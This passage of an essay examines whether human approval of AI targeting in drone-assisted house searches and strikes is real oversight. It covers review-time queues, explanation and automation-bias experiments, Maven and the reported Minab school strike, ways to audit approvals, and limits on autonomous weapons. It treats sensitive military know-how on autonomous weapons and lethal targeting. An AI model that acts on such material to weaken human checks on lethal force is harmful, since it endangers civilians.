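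These were civilians doing an unhurried online task with no lives at stake. A sergeant in a hurry would probably read faster or skip the explanation, so the multipliers are only a rough guide to how much longer careful reading takes. To apply them to the house, suppose that the squad leader spends 4 seconds of the usual 8-second review looking at the picture and its label, and 4 seconds on everything else. As before, each drone raises one alert a minute on average.

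| Explanation | Looking and reading | Whole review | Work from six drones each minute | Most drones the squad leader can keep up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 seconds | 8 seconds | 48 seconds | 7 |
| Highlighting | 7.6 seconds | 11.6 seconds | 70 seconds | 5 |
| Chart | 12.8 seconds | 16.8 seconds | 101 seconds | 3 |
| Text | 16 seconds | 20 seconds | 120 seconds | 2 |

All three kinds of explanation would create more than a minute of work every minute. The figures in the last column are also optimistic, because with five drones and highlighting, the squad leader would be busy 97 percent of the time, and if the search went on long enough, the average alert would wait more than five minutes.

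Practice would shorten the reading, but probably not by enough. Even if a well-trained squad leader could review each alert in 15 seconds, including reading a chart or text, six drones would create 90 seconds of work a minute. The squad leader could answer only four of every six alerts. After three minutes, six alerts would be waiting, and the next would wait 90 seconds. With three drones, the squad leader could keep up, but the average wait would be 45 seconds, compared with 5 seconds without explanations.

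Many participants avoided these delays by not reading the explanations. In 45 percent of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. To test attention in the second round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 percent missed it. These people were not necessarily careless, because the case was the easiest in the set, they had all already answered it correctly, and the AI agreed with them.

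That is exactly what worries me about the result for a squad leader.

Participants spent only about half as long on the AI's advice when it matched their first choice. So a squad leader who has mistaken a curtain rod for a rifle would be least likely to study the explanation when the software has made the same mistake.

### Explanations that persuade

A delay might be worthwhile if explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. When the AI disagreed with them, participants in the student experiment switched to its answer 48 percent of the time if it was right and 34 percent if it was wrong. Charts and text made people more willing to switch, but not always to the right answer. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text gave up a wrong answer 77 percent of the time and a right answer 73 percent. People who had used AI before were more discerning, at 51 and 37 percent.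 Spillner and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the data, and the groups were small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-planned experiment that supports the same conclusion, led by a researcher at the US Army's research laboratory. In the experiment, 320 people predicted either a person's income bracket or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, which was right about 70 percent of the time. Three-quarters also saw the model's written explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

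The explanations made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, and much of the increase came when the AI was wrong. Extremely persuasive explanations also slowed people down. The true delay was longer than the measured one, because the text appeared word by word and the clock started only once it was complete. The experiment used GPT-4o, now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect the newer ones to change the pattern much.

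If a machine is almost always right, following it more often does little harm. But in the example house with three fighters, a quarter of the software's "armed person" flags are wrong. An explanation that made the squad leader more willing to approve every flag would weaken the check the squad leader is there to provide.

### Advice under time pressure

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) had about 300 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, which was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group saw only the advice, another also saw the most important words highlighted, and a third also saw an argument written by ChatGPT. These arguments were not faithful explanations, since ChatGPT could write one for either answer. In some rounds, participants earned a bonus only if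 they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

The group with ChatGPT's arguments was the most accurate overall, but the time limit also hurt it most, making its members worse at accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. Participants spent an average of 20 seconds on each review when they had 30, so the researchers blame rushing. A squad leader might also hurry even when there is time to look again.

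Experts also rely on advice when they are short of time. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. A timer ran for half of the images. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI, but it also seemed to weaken their confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. When the timer was running, AI estimates that matched an expert's own earlier mistake had less of an advantage over other AI estimates. The AI gave no reasons for its numbers, so the study tested advice rather than explanations, but it is still relevant to the squad leader, who also has to judge an image quickly.

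In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject a program's advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission. They also varied how much of the program's reasoning the display showed. Showing more of it made participants more accurate. The shorter time limit made them less accurate and increased their workload, and showing more of the reasoning did not offset either effect.

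### Explanations from several drones at once

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested explanations in simulated searches by several drones. In an early version of their display, a box opened whenever a drone changed its behaviour, for example by flying lower because it had detected mist. When several drones did this at once, 83 percent of the students who tried the display could not understand or check everything that was happening.

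The researchers then simplified the display and showed 90-second recordings to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In two of the recordings, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that was not there. Of the online workers who saw brief explanations, 64 percent understood what both drones were doing, compared with 48 percent of those who saw detailed ones. Only about 16 online workers watched each recording, so the difference is two or three people.

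Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that workload rises with the number of drone actions and accompanying explanations. The median workload score was 66.0 and 72.5 in the two recordings with a single event, and 86.0 and 84.5 in the two just described, which had a second event. But a second event adds work even without an explanation, so this difference doesn't isolate the effect of explanations. The comparison between brief and detailed explanations is more informative, and the detailed version had a slightly lower score (84.5 against 86.0). The experiment therefore suggests that detail can make people miss things, but not that it makes the work feel harder.

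Explanations also did not prevent people from believing a drone's incorrect classification. In one recording, a drone began tracking an object it had wrongly identified as a person, and five of the seven experienced viewers believed a person was there. The detailed explanations included still pictures from the drone's camera so that viewers could check the classification, but a few viewers looked at these instead of the live video, even though a still picture, like a label, can be out of date.

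The researchers recommend brief messages, icons instead of text where possible, and details only when the software's confidence is low. This would save a squad leader a lot of reading. But detectors can be overconfident in unfamiliar places, so the details might be missing for some of the labels that most need checking.

### Displays that helped without slowing people down

Research on agent transparency, or showing people what an automated system is doing and why, has produced more encouraging results. In 2014 Jessie Chen of the US Army Research Laboratory and her colleagues proposed three levels of information. The first covers the system's goals and intentions, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds what it expects to happen. A drone might report that it is searching the back bedroom, that it chose this room because it heard movement, and that it expects to finish before the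 soldiers arrive.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) found that people managing several unmanned vehicles performed better when the software agent assisting them gave more information about its reasoning. Their response times and workload did not increase.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an even better result. Students made correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload when they used a fuller display of a program's reasoning. The 131 students each made 200 choices between two unmanned vehicles, with up to 25 seconds per choice. The program recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. The fuller display showed which vehicle the program rated better on travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery, and how it had adjusted these figures for conditions such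 as rain.

So explanations do not always slow people down. This display probably did not because it spared the students from having to compare the vehicles and adjust the figures themselves. An outline around the man's hands could help a squad leader in the same way. A sentence about why the object resembles a rifle probably would not, because the squad leader would still have to look at the object.

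The fuller display helped students accept good advice but not reject bad advice, even though it contained signs of the program's mistakes, such as no rain symbol when the program had overlooked rain. Telling students whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident had no overall benefit. When it was less confident, they rejected more of both its bad and its good advice, and they took longer to decide.

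*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which fuller displays again made people more accurate. Letting people choose how much to see was no better than giving everyone the same display. A button that opens an explanation may therefore be less useful to a squad leader than a few well-chosen details that are always on screen.

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ships' navigators interpret the output of a system for avoiding collisions and groundings in 16 traffic situations. More detailed displays improved the navigators' understanding of the situation without adding to their workload. But when the display included the system's reasoning, they needed more time to understand what the system had decided and planned to do. The researchers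 advise developers to be careful about using such displays where time is critical.

All of these tasks allowed more time than a soldier has to make a decision in a doorway. The vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and her colleagues allowed 12 or 25 seconds for one decision at a time, and navigators often have minutes to avoid another ship. The results are therefore good evidence for giving a squad leader fuller displays while the soldiers are still outside and the drones are searching, but they provide little evidence about what would help once a soldier and a stranger are facing each other.

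### Knowing a machine from training

Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that soldiers need to predict what a machine will do more than they need to understand it. Many existing autonomous weapons contain no AI, and soldiers can use them responsibly if they know when the weapons will and won't work. He thinks explanations of more complicated software mainly help the engineers who design and repair it.

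Wood's argument depends on whether a person is supervising the machine during the mission. If the human is out of the loop, nobody reads the explanations until the mission is over, so they are useless before then. If a person is in or on the loop, a short explanation may omit the detail that matters, while a long one takes too much time. Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality. A commander might assume that anyone can supervise an explainable system, and give it to a soldier who has trained only on a similar one.

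Wood would rather treat soldiers like the handlers of military dogs. A handler cannot read a dog's mind but learns from long experience when it is reliable and when it may misbehave. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including one that means Buddy has smelled food and needs to go on the lead immediately. He could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic than usual, but the stranger would not know what is usual for Buddy.

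A squad leader who has trained with the same detector for months might know that it often mistakes long objects for rifles in dim rooms. When the label "armed person" appears over a dim picture, the squad leader already knows, without reading an explanation, to ask for another view if there is time.

Wood also points to the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet in 1988 and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He attributes the mistake to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. An explanation of the system's internal workings would not have fixed any of these problems.

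The argument is persuasive about where the time for learning should come from, but it rests on analogies rather than experiments. Unlike a dog, a detector can change its behaviour overnight after a software update, and a replacement drone may run a different version. A detector may also work well in every training building and then fail in a house full of plaster dust. Long experience can make a soldier complacent, particularly if the detector was nearly always right in training. Handlers would need to practise in darkness and dust and with unfamiliar objects, and to practise again after every major update.

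### Testing, rehearsal and review

Training is also a good time to use explanations, because nobody has to read them in a few seconds. Wood accepts that knowing why a system makes certain decisions might help soldiers learn its limits faster.

Developers can study the detector's explanations before the squad receives the drones. Suppose the detector wrongly reports weapons in 40 test pictures of dim rooms, and the explanations usually highlight the edge of a door frame. One highlighted picture could mislead, but a pattern across 40 gives the developers something to test. They can edit the door frames out of the pictures and rerun the detector. If the false alarms disappear, they have found a cause and can add more pictures of door frames to the training data.

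The squad can then rehearse in a mock house at full speed with labels alone. Afterwards, the soldiers can replay every wrong label with its explanation and take as long as they need. The lessons should fit into a few short rules, such as getting a second view before trusting "armed person" in a dark room. The soldiers may also decide not to give the software certain jobs. Salmanowitz describes a similar process, in which operators study a system's explanations in simulations before choosing what to delegate to it.

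After a real operation, explanations can help investigators find out why a label was wrong. Kovite's comparison with people is most convincing here. Investigators who have saved the picture and the exact version of the software can repeat the classification, changing one detail at a time. They cannot do that with a soldier, who may sincerely give the wrong reason for a decision. To understand why the squad leader acted on the label, investigators also need to know when the alert appeared, what the squad leader opened and for how long, and when the first soldier reached the door.

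## Approving or refusing, and telling a decision from a formality

A squad leader who presses "approve" may have made their own judgment about the man in the bedroom or only accepted the software's label. A log of button presses looks the same in both cases. Oliverio reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian AI-governance researcher, told members of Congress at a September 2026 hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that in many situations the person making the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. US policy does not specify how much of these a person needs. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate".

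### What an approval requires

An approval is a decision only if the commander could have refused for a good reason. For the squad leader in the example house, that takes four things:

- The squad leader can see evidence apart from the label, such as the man's hands or a report from a soldier at the window. A high confidence score from the same software does not qualify.
- The squad leader knows what would change the answer. Empty hands, raised hands or a child behind the man might each lead to a refusal. If nothing in the picture could, there is no point in looking at it.
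- The squad leader has time to refuse before the drone or a soldier acts.
- The squad leader is free to refuse. The drone holds fire if nobody answers, and a refusal needs no more justification than an approval.

Freedom to refuse is the hardest of the four conditions to guarantee. An army can promise not to punish a sergeant for refusing, but the sergeant knows that a refusal may get a soldier killed. An approval that meets all four conditions can still be wrong, because the man identified as a target may be holding something that looks exactly like a rifle but isn't one.

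### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Commanders show automation bias when they rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion when they reject advice that is better than their own judgment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the squad leader would by approving a shot at a man with a curtain rod. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as the squad leader would by overlooking a rifle that the software had missed in the kitchen.

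Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct classification. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as an airliner in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment and shot it down. This seems to conflict with Wood, who partly blames overconfidence in the same system. The US Navy's investigation helps reconcile the two accounts. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, while crew members reported a descending aircraft with a military code. The crew may have been very confident in their equipment and still disbelieved or misread its readings. If they misread them, the disaster is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion, because they did not knowingly reject the system's advice.

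Patriot crews made the opposite mistake in Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, a missile from another Patriot battery killed the pilot of the US Navy F/A-18. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes both shootdowns to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in the automated system. The units' habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings made the errors more likely to kill.

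People remember these cases because they ended in disaster, so the cases cannot show how often crews wrongly accept or reject a machine's advice. Experiments can measure this, although their participants are not in danger.

### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

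People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew the least about AI, 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with no knowledge of AI are wary of it, people with a little trust it too much, and people with a lot come closer to trusting it the right amount.

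This is a plausible reading, but much of the advice was right, so changing an answer doesn't necessarily show too much trust in the machine. The participants also did little better than chance in the five practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse by taking advice that is right half the time.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To study mistakes, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

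| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of rounds with an algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of the same rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following an algorithm's advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than people, minus those who disagreed | −6.9 points | +26.6 points |

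The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft, so they had less need of advice. But after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 percent lower. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated.

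The figures do not support the researchers' further conclusion that both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The study counted advice as followed only when a participant changed an answer to match it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and an algorithm advising in four of nine conditions, about 524 rounds should have included an algorithm's advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet was already right and the algorithm agreed, leaving nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The 44 percent is probably far too high as an estimate of algorithm aversion.

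The cadets were students rather than experienced sergeants. They volunteered for a 12-minute survey in return for a small amount of course credit, and they were not in combat. The public had taken the survey in 2022, when fewer people had used AI, so West Point's training may not explain the whole difference between the two groups. The test also left out errors of omission.

The order of events may matter more than any of this for the squad leader. Every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice, but in the house the squad leader sees the label "armed person" at the same time as the picture, and so never forms an opinion without it.

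### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much more deference. Participants played a drone operator and saw eight grey images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for "enemy" or "civilian". One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which it had been. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot said that it could be wrong, but nobody told the participants that it agreed or disagreed at random.

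In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their answer 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed it 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent. Decisions about the missile followed the same pattern. A humanlike robot made little difference, since people still changed their minds 65 percent of the time when a machine only displayed its answer in a text box. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it to begin with. When the robot agreed, people became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no information about whether they were right.

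The numbers look far worse than the cadets', but Holbrook and colleagues counted only cases of disagreement, while the 8 and 18 percent above include rounds in which wrong advice matched a wrong first answer. If people's first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in practice, the cadets gave up a right answer about one time in ten when the algorithm contradicted it, and the public about one time in three.

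Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what people could check. Holbrook's participants could no longer see the symbol when the robot gave its opinion, so they could compare that opinion only with a fading memory. In the easier rounds of the aircraft test, people could see the evidence in the picture. A squad leader looking at a dim, blurred image of a man's hands is closer to the situation of Holbrook's participants. But none of those participants were soldiers, and the researchers stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures. The study is good evidence that uncertain people defer to machines, but it gives little indication of how often a trained sergeant would do so.

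*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, is more reassuring. Participants who received advice from a robot often questioned its moral understanding, and none described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." People may well resist a machine's advice more on a moral question than on what a picture shows. However, the participants were describing their own reasoning, and Kovite's examples from psychology show how readily people give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Holbrook's participants might also have denied following their robot blindly.

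Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Such measures reduced overreliance in an earlier experiment on planning healthy meals. In the house, the first alert could show only "person, back bedroom", with the software's label added once the squad leader had said what the man was holding. This would let the squad leader form their own opinion first, but it would delay the "armed person" warning to soldiers near the door by a few seconds. Withholding the label makes sense while the soldiers are still outside, but not when they are about to go in.

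### Approval at volume in Gaza and Iran

Reviews also become less thorough when there are too many of them. The reported 20-second approvals of Lavender's targets in Gaza may be an example, but Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such short reviews were probably wrong. Drawing on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say the way Israel used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

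An approval can be a formality under either of the two accounts, but the failures differ. If officers rushed, they may have trusted the software too much. If commanders had decided in advance that a certain level of confidence was enough, an officer who approved quickly may have been following orders, and the decision that mattered was the commanders' choice of that level.

The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, involved much larger numbers. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports strikes on more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. US planners used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and helps choose targets. Former officials told O'Connor that such systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them might be unable to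 keep up.

A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. That interval doesn't show how long each review took, because many people worked at once and some targets had been on file for years. Fifty people sharing the work around the clock could have spent more than an hour on each target. But armies adopt this software partly to need fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people work that had taken a targeting cell with more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. With fewer people finding targets, fewer will know a target well enough to object to striking it.

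### AI's part in the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not released its report by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest.

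Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, who describe an old error in the data. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database.

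AI seems to have been used later, when staff finalised the targets. Officials said that some personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven helped them do in minutes much of the target-list work that had once taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon's civilian-protection teams, which had lost staff, did not review the site. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools that look for inconsistencies in the data.

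If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. CNN's sources gave a different account, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". In that case, people dismissed a correct warning from a machine. Both accounts could be true if different people or programs were involved, and only the unreleased report is likely to settle it.

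No public evidence shows that an AI system selected the school or decided to attack it. Reports conflict on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model built into Maven. Air Force Times describes it as ranking targets and drafting legal justifications for strikes. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News for *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing this target. Many newspaper accounts of the inquiry repeat a single Bloomberg investigation, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

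Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether AI mistook the school for a target is too narrow, because AI also changes the conditions under which people make military and legal judgments. This fits the account given by officials, including Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region and has said that people kept final authority over what to attack and when. That may be true of Minab, but somebody still approved a strike on a school with a playground visible from space.

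### How an auditor could spot a formality

To check whether a squad leader's approvals are real decisions, an auditor could examine refusal rates, review times, responses to planted false labels, and logs. None of the experiments above tested these measures, and each can mislead.

Refusal rates are the easiest measure to collect. In the example house with three fighters, a quarter of the "armed person" flags are wrong, so a squad leader who never refuses one is not checking them. But the table shows that a refusal rate alone cannot identify a good supervisor.

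| Squad leader | Flags refused | Approved flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 75% |
| Has a poor view and catches 20% of false alarms | 9% | 78% |
| Has a good view and catches 80% of false alarms | 24% | 93% |
| Refuses 24% of flags at random | 24% | 75% |

As before, the squad leaders who look at the pictures also wrongly refuse 5 percent of the correct flags. The good supervisor and the one who refuses at random have the same refusal rate, so an army that set a quota for refusals would encourage random refusals. The right rate also depends on the software and the house. If only 2 percent of flags were wrong, the same good supervisor would refuse about 6 or 7 percent of all flags. An auditor used to the first house might mistake that lower rate for carelessness.

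Review times can show that a squad leader approved targets without studying the picture, for example when answers regularly arrive half a second after it opens. A long review doesn't prove that the picture was studied, since the squad leader may have spent 15 of the 20 seconds on the radio. A short review may be sound if the squad leader had already been watching the man for a minute. Requiring every review to last at least ten seconds would mostly teach people to wait before answering.

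Planted false labels test the squad leader directly. During an exercise, the auditor adds the label "armed person" to recorded pictures of people holding brooms and counts how many the squad leader refuses. Nobody should do this when a weapon could fire. The auditor also needs many trials, because a squad leader who catches eight of ten false labels might have a true rate from about 44 to 97 percent. A squad leader who refuses everything would catch every false label, so the exercise must also include correct labels, preferably some that look doubtful. Leaving a few armed people unlabelled would test for errors of omission.

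Such tests can still overstate how well people catch false labels, because people who expect false labels look harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. A squad leader who does well in an exercise where half the labels are false may do much worse after three weeks in which every label was right.

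In another test, based on Holbrook's method, the auditor shows several squad leaders the same recorded pictures with different labels. If their answers follow the labels even when the man's hands are clearly visible, the software is in effect making the decision. The pictures have to be clear enough for people to judge without the label, because it is reasonable to give the label some weight when a picture is dim.

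Logs can record whether the squad leader opened the picture, dismissed a warning or asked for another view, but not what the squad leader was looking at or thinking. Written reasons are even less reliable if software supplies them. If Maven drafts a legal justification for each strike, as Air Force Times reports, a strike file could contain a careful argument that nobody had considered. An auditor would learn more from what people changed in the draft, although leaving a good draft alone is not a fault. Logs are of little use to the public if the army that keeps them decides whether anyone else may see them, as the wait for the Minab report suggests.

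### Who answers for a wrong approval

In March, officials briefed on the Minab inquiry said the strike was ultimately "human error", whatever the investigators found about AI, according to a Futurism report citing The New York Times. In one sense this must be right, because software cannot stand trial or resign. But the description doesn't identify which people were at fault, and many could have been, from the analysts who kept the database to the officials who ordered such a large attack so quickly.

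Under the law of war, both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, so the burden does not fall only on the last person to approve. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a court convicts anyone. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime.

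Convicting an individual is harder, because prosecutors usually have to show what that person knew or intended. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that the failure to take precautions was so obvious that the people who prepared the strike could hardly deny accepting the risk of hitting civilians. If the reporting is right, that conclusion seems too quick, because the analyst who noticed the changes did not choose the target, and the people who approved it may never have seen the analyst's notes. An organisation can therefore have all the information needed to prevent a strike even if nobody in it knows enough to be guilty of a crime.

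Responsibility for a mistaken approval should fall on the people who controlled the conditions under which it was made. Suppose the squad leader in the house approves a shot at a man who turns out to be holding a curtain rod. If the squad leader had 20 seconds and a clear picture available but did not look at it, the fault is largely the squad leader's. If a company commander had assigned one person to six drones and ordered an answer to every alert within five seconds, most of the fault is the company commander's. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that when standing procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from senior officers and not from the operator's bias. If the developers knew that the detector mistook long objects for rifles in dim rooms and did not tell the army, they share the blame.

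This does not excuse a squad leader who knows that the approvals are a formality and keeps giving them. A leader who cannot see the man's hands can usually refuse, or at least report that the checks have become impossible. The leader has a better excuse when a soldier is already in the doorway and a refusal might get that soldier killed. To tell these cases apart, investigators need to know who pressed the button and who set the number of drones, the time limit and the score at which the software reports a weapon.

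## Setting limits for moments when nobody can decide in time

If the first soldier will reach the back bedroom in two seconds, the squad leader has no time to review how the drone has classified the man inside. At that point, an armed drone's actions depend on decisions people made earlier. Dutch researchers at TNO call this prior control.

### Limits on place, time, targets and attacks

Someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A commander can reduce this uncertainty by limiting what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times.

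| Limit | Possible setting for the house | What it prevents | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Attack only in the back bedroom | An attack in the kitchen, where two people are standing | Satellite navigation works badly indoors, so the drone may mistake one room for another |
| Duration | Attack only during the first minute | An attack based on what the squad knew an hour ago | A child can run into the room after ten seconds |
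| Target type | Attack only people labelled "armed person" | An attack on somebody whose hands are plainly empty | A man with a curtain rod may get the same label |
| Number of attacks | Attack once | The same mistake several times over | The first attack may be the mistake |

Suppose the squad leader lets the drones attack anyone they label "armed person", and every attack kills. With the software described earlier, the chance of killing at least one person who is not a fighter is 61 percent. Allowing only one attack in the whole house cuts that to about 21 percent, if the drones come across people in random order, but it leaves at least two of the three fighters alive. A cap helps most when errors cluster, for example when dust causes the software to repeatedly detect rifles that aren't there, because it stops the drones after the first mistaken attack.

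Drones that share a cap, though, have to tell one another when they have used it up, and walls may block that message. Six drones with one attack each could still attack six people. Arming only one drone, with one charge, would enforce the cap without radio messages.

A time limit is similarly robust because the drone needs only a clock to apply it. How short it should be depends on how often people come and go, since a neighbour investigating the noise may enter the attack zone after the squad leader has drawn it. If new people enter the house at random, on average once every ten minutes, the chance that someone has entered since the squad leader last checked is about 10 percent after one minute, 39 percent after five and 95 percent after half an hour.

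Limits on target type work well when the type largely determines whether an attack is lawful, as with an incoming mortar shell. They are least useful in a house, where an "armed person" could be an enemy fighter or a householder with a rifle.

### What a drone does when it loses contact

A squad should expect to lose contact with its drones indoors. If each of the six is independently out of contact 10 percent of the time, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one is out of contact at any given moment. So somebody has to choose before the search what a drone does when its link fails.

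| Response | Advantage in the house | Danger in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The drone doesn't blunder into another room | It uses up its battery where nobody can see its pictures, and a fighter could seize it |
| Withdraw | A few metres may be enough to restore the link, and the drone brings its recordings with it | Nobody is watching the room, and the drone may meet the soldiers in the corridor |
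| Continue an unarmed search | The drone can report the remaining rooms once it is back in contact | Its reports may be out of date, and residents may panic with nobody to notice |
| Attack | A fighter cannot save himself by blocking the signal | Nobody can stop the drone if the man surrenders or a child comes in |

An unarmed drone should usually keep searching. It cannot kill anyone, and a late report is better than none as long as the screen shows how old the report is. An armed drone should withdraw, because holding its position leaves an explosive charge in a room full of people, and an unarmed drone could gather the same information more safely. A relay drone in the hall would make communication gaps rarer for both.

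The objection to withdrawing is that an enemy with a jammer can send the drones home. But if a drone attacks when it loses contact, even a thick wall can remove human supervision without anyone deciding to remove it.

"Attack" also covers both finishing an attack that a person has already approved and starting a new one. If the squad leader approves an attack on the man by the bed and the link fails a moment later, a drone that carries on is doing what the squad leader wanted at the time. Carrying on can still go wrong. The F-15E crew over Kosovo would have hit the church if their weapon had lost its link ten seconds before they turned it away.

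### Drones that finish the attack in Ukraine

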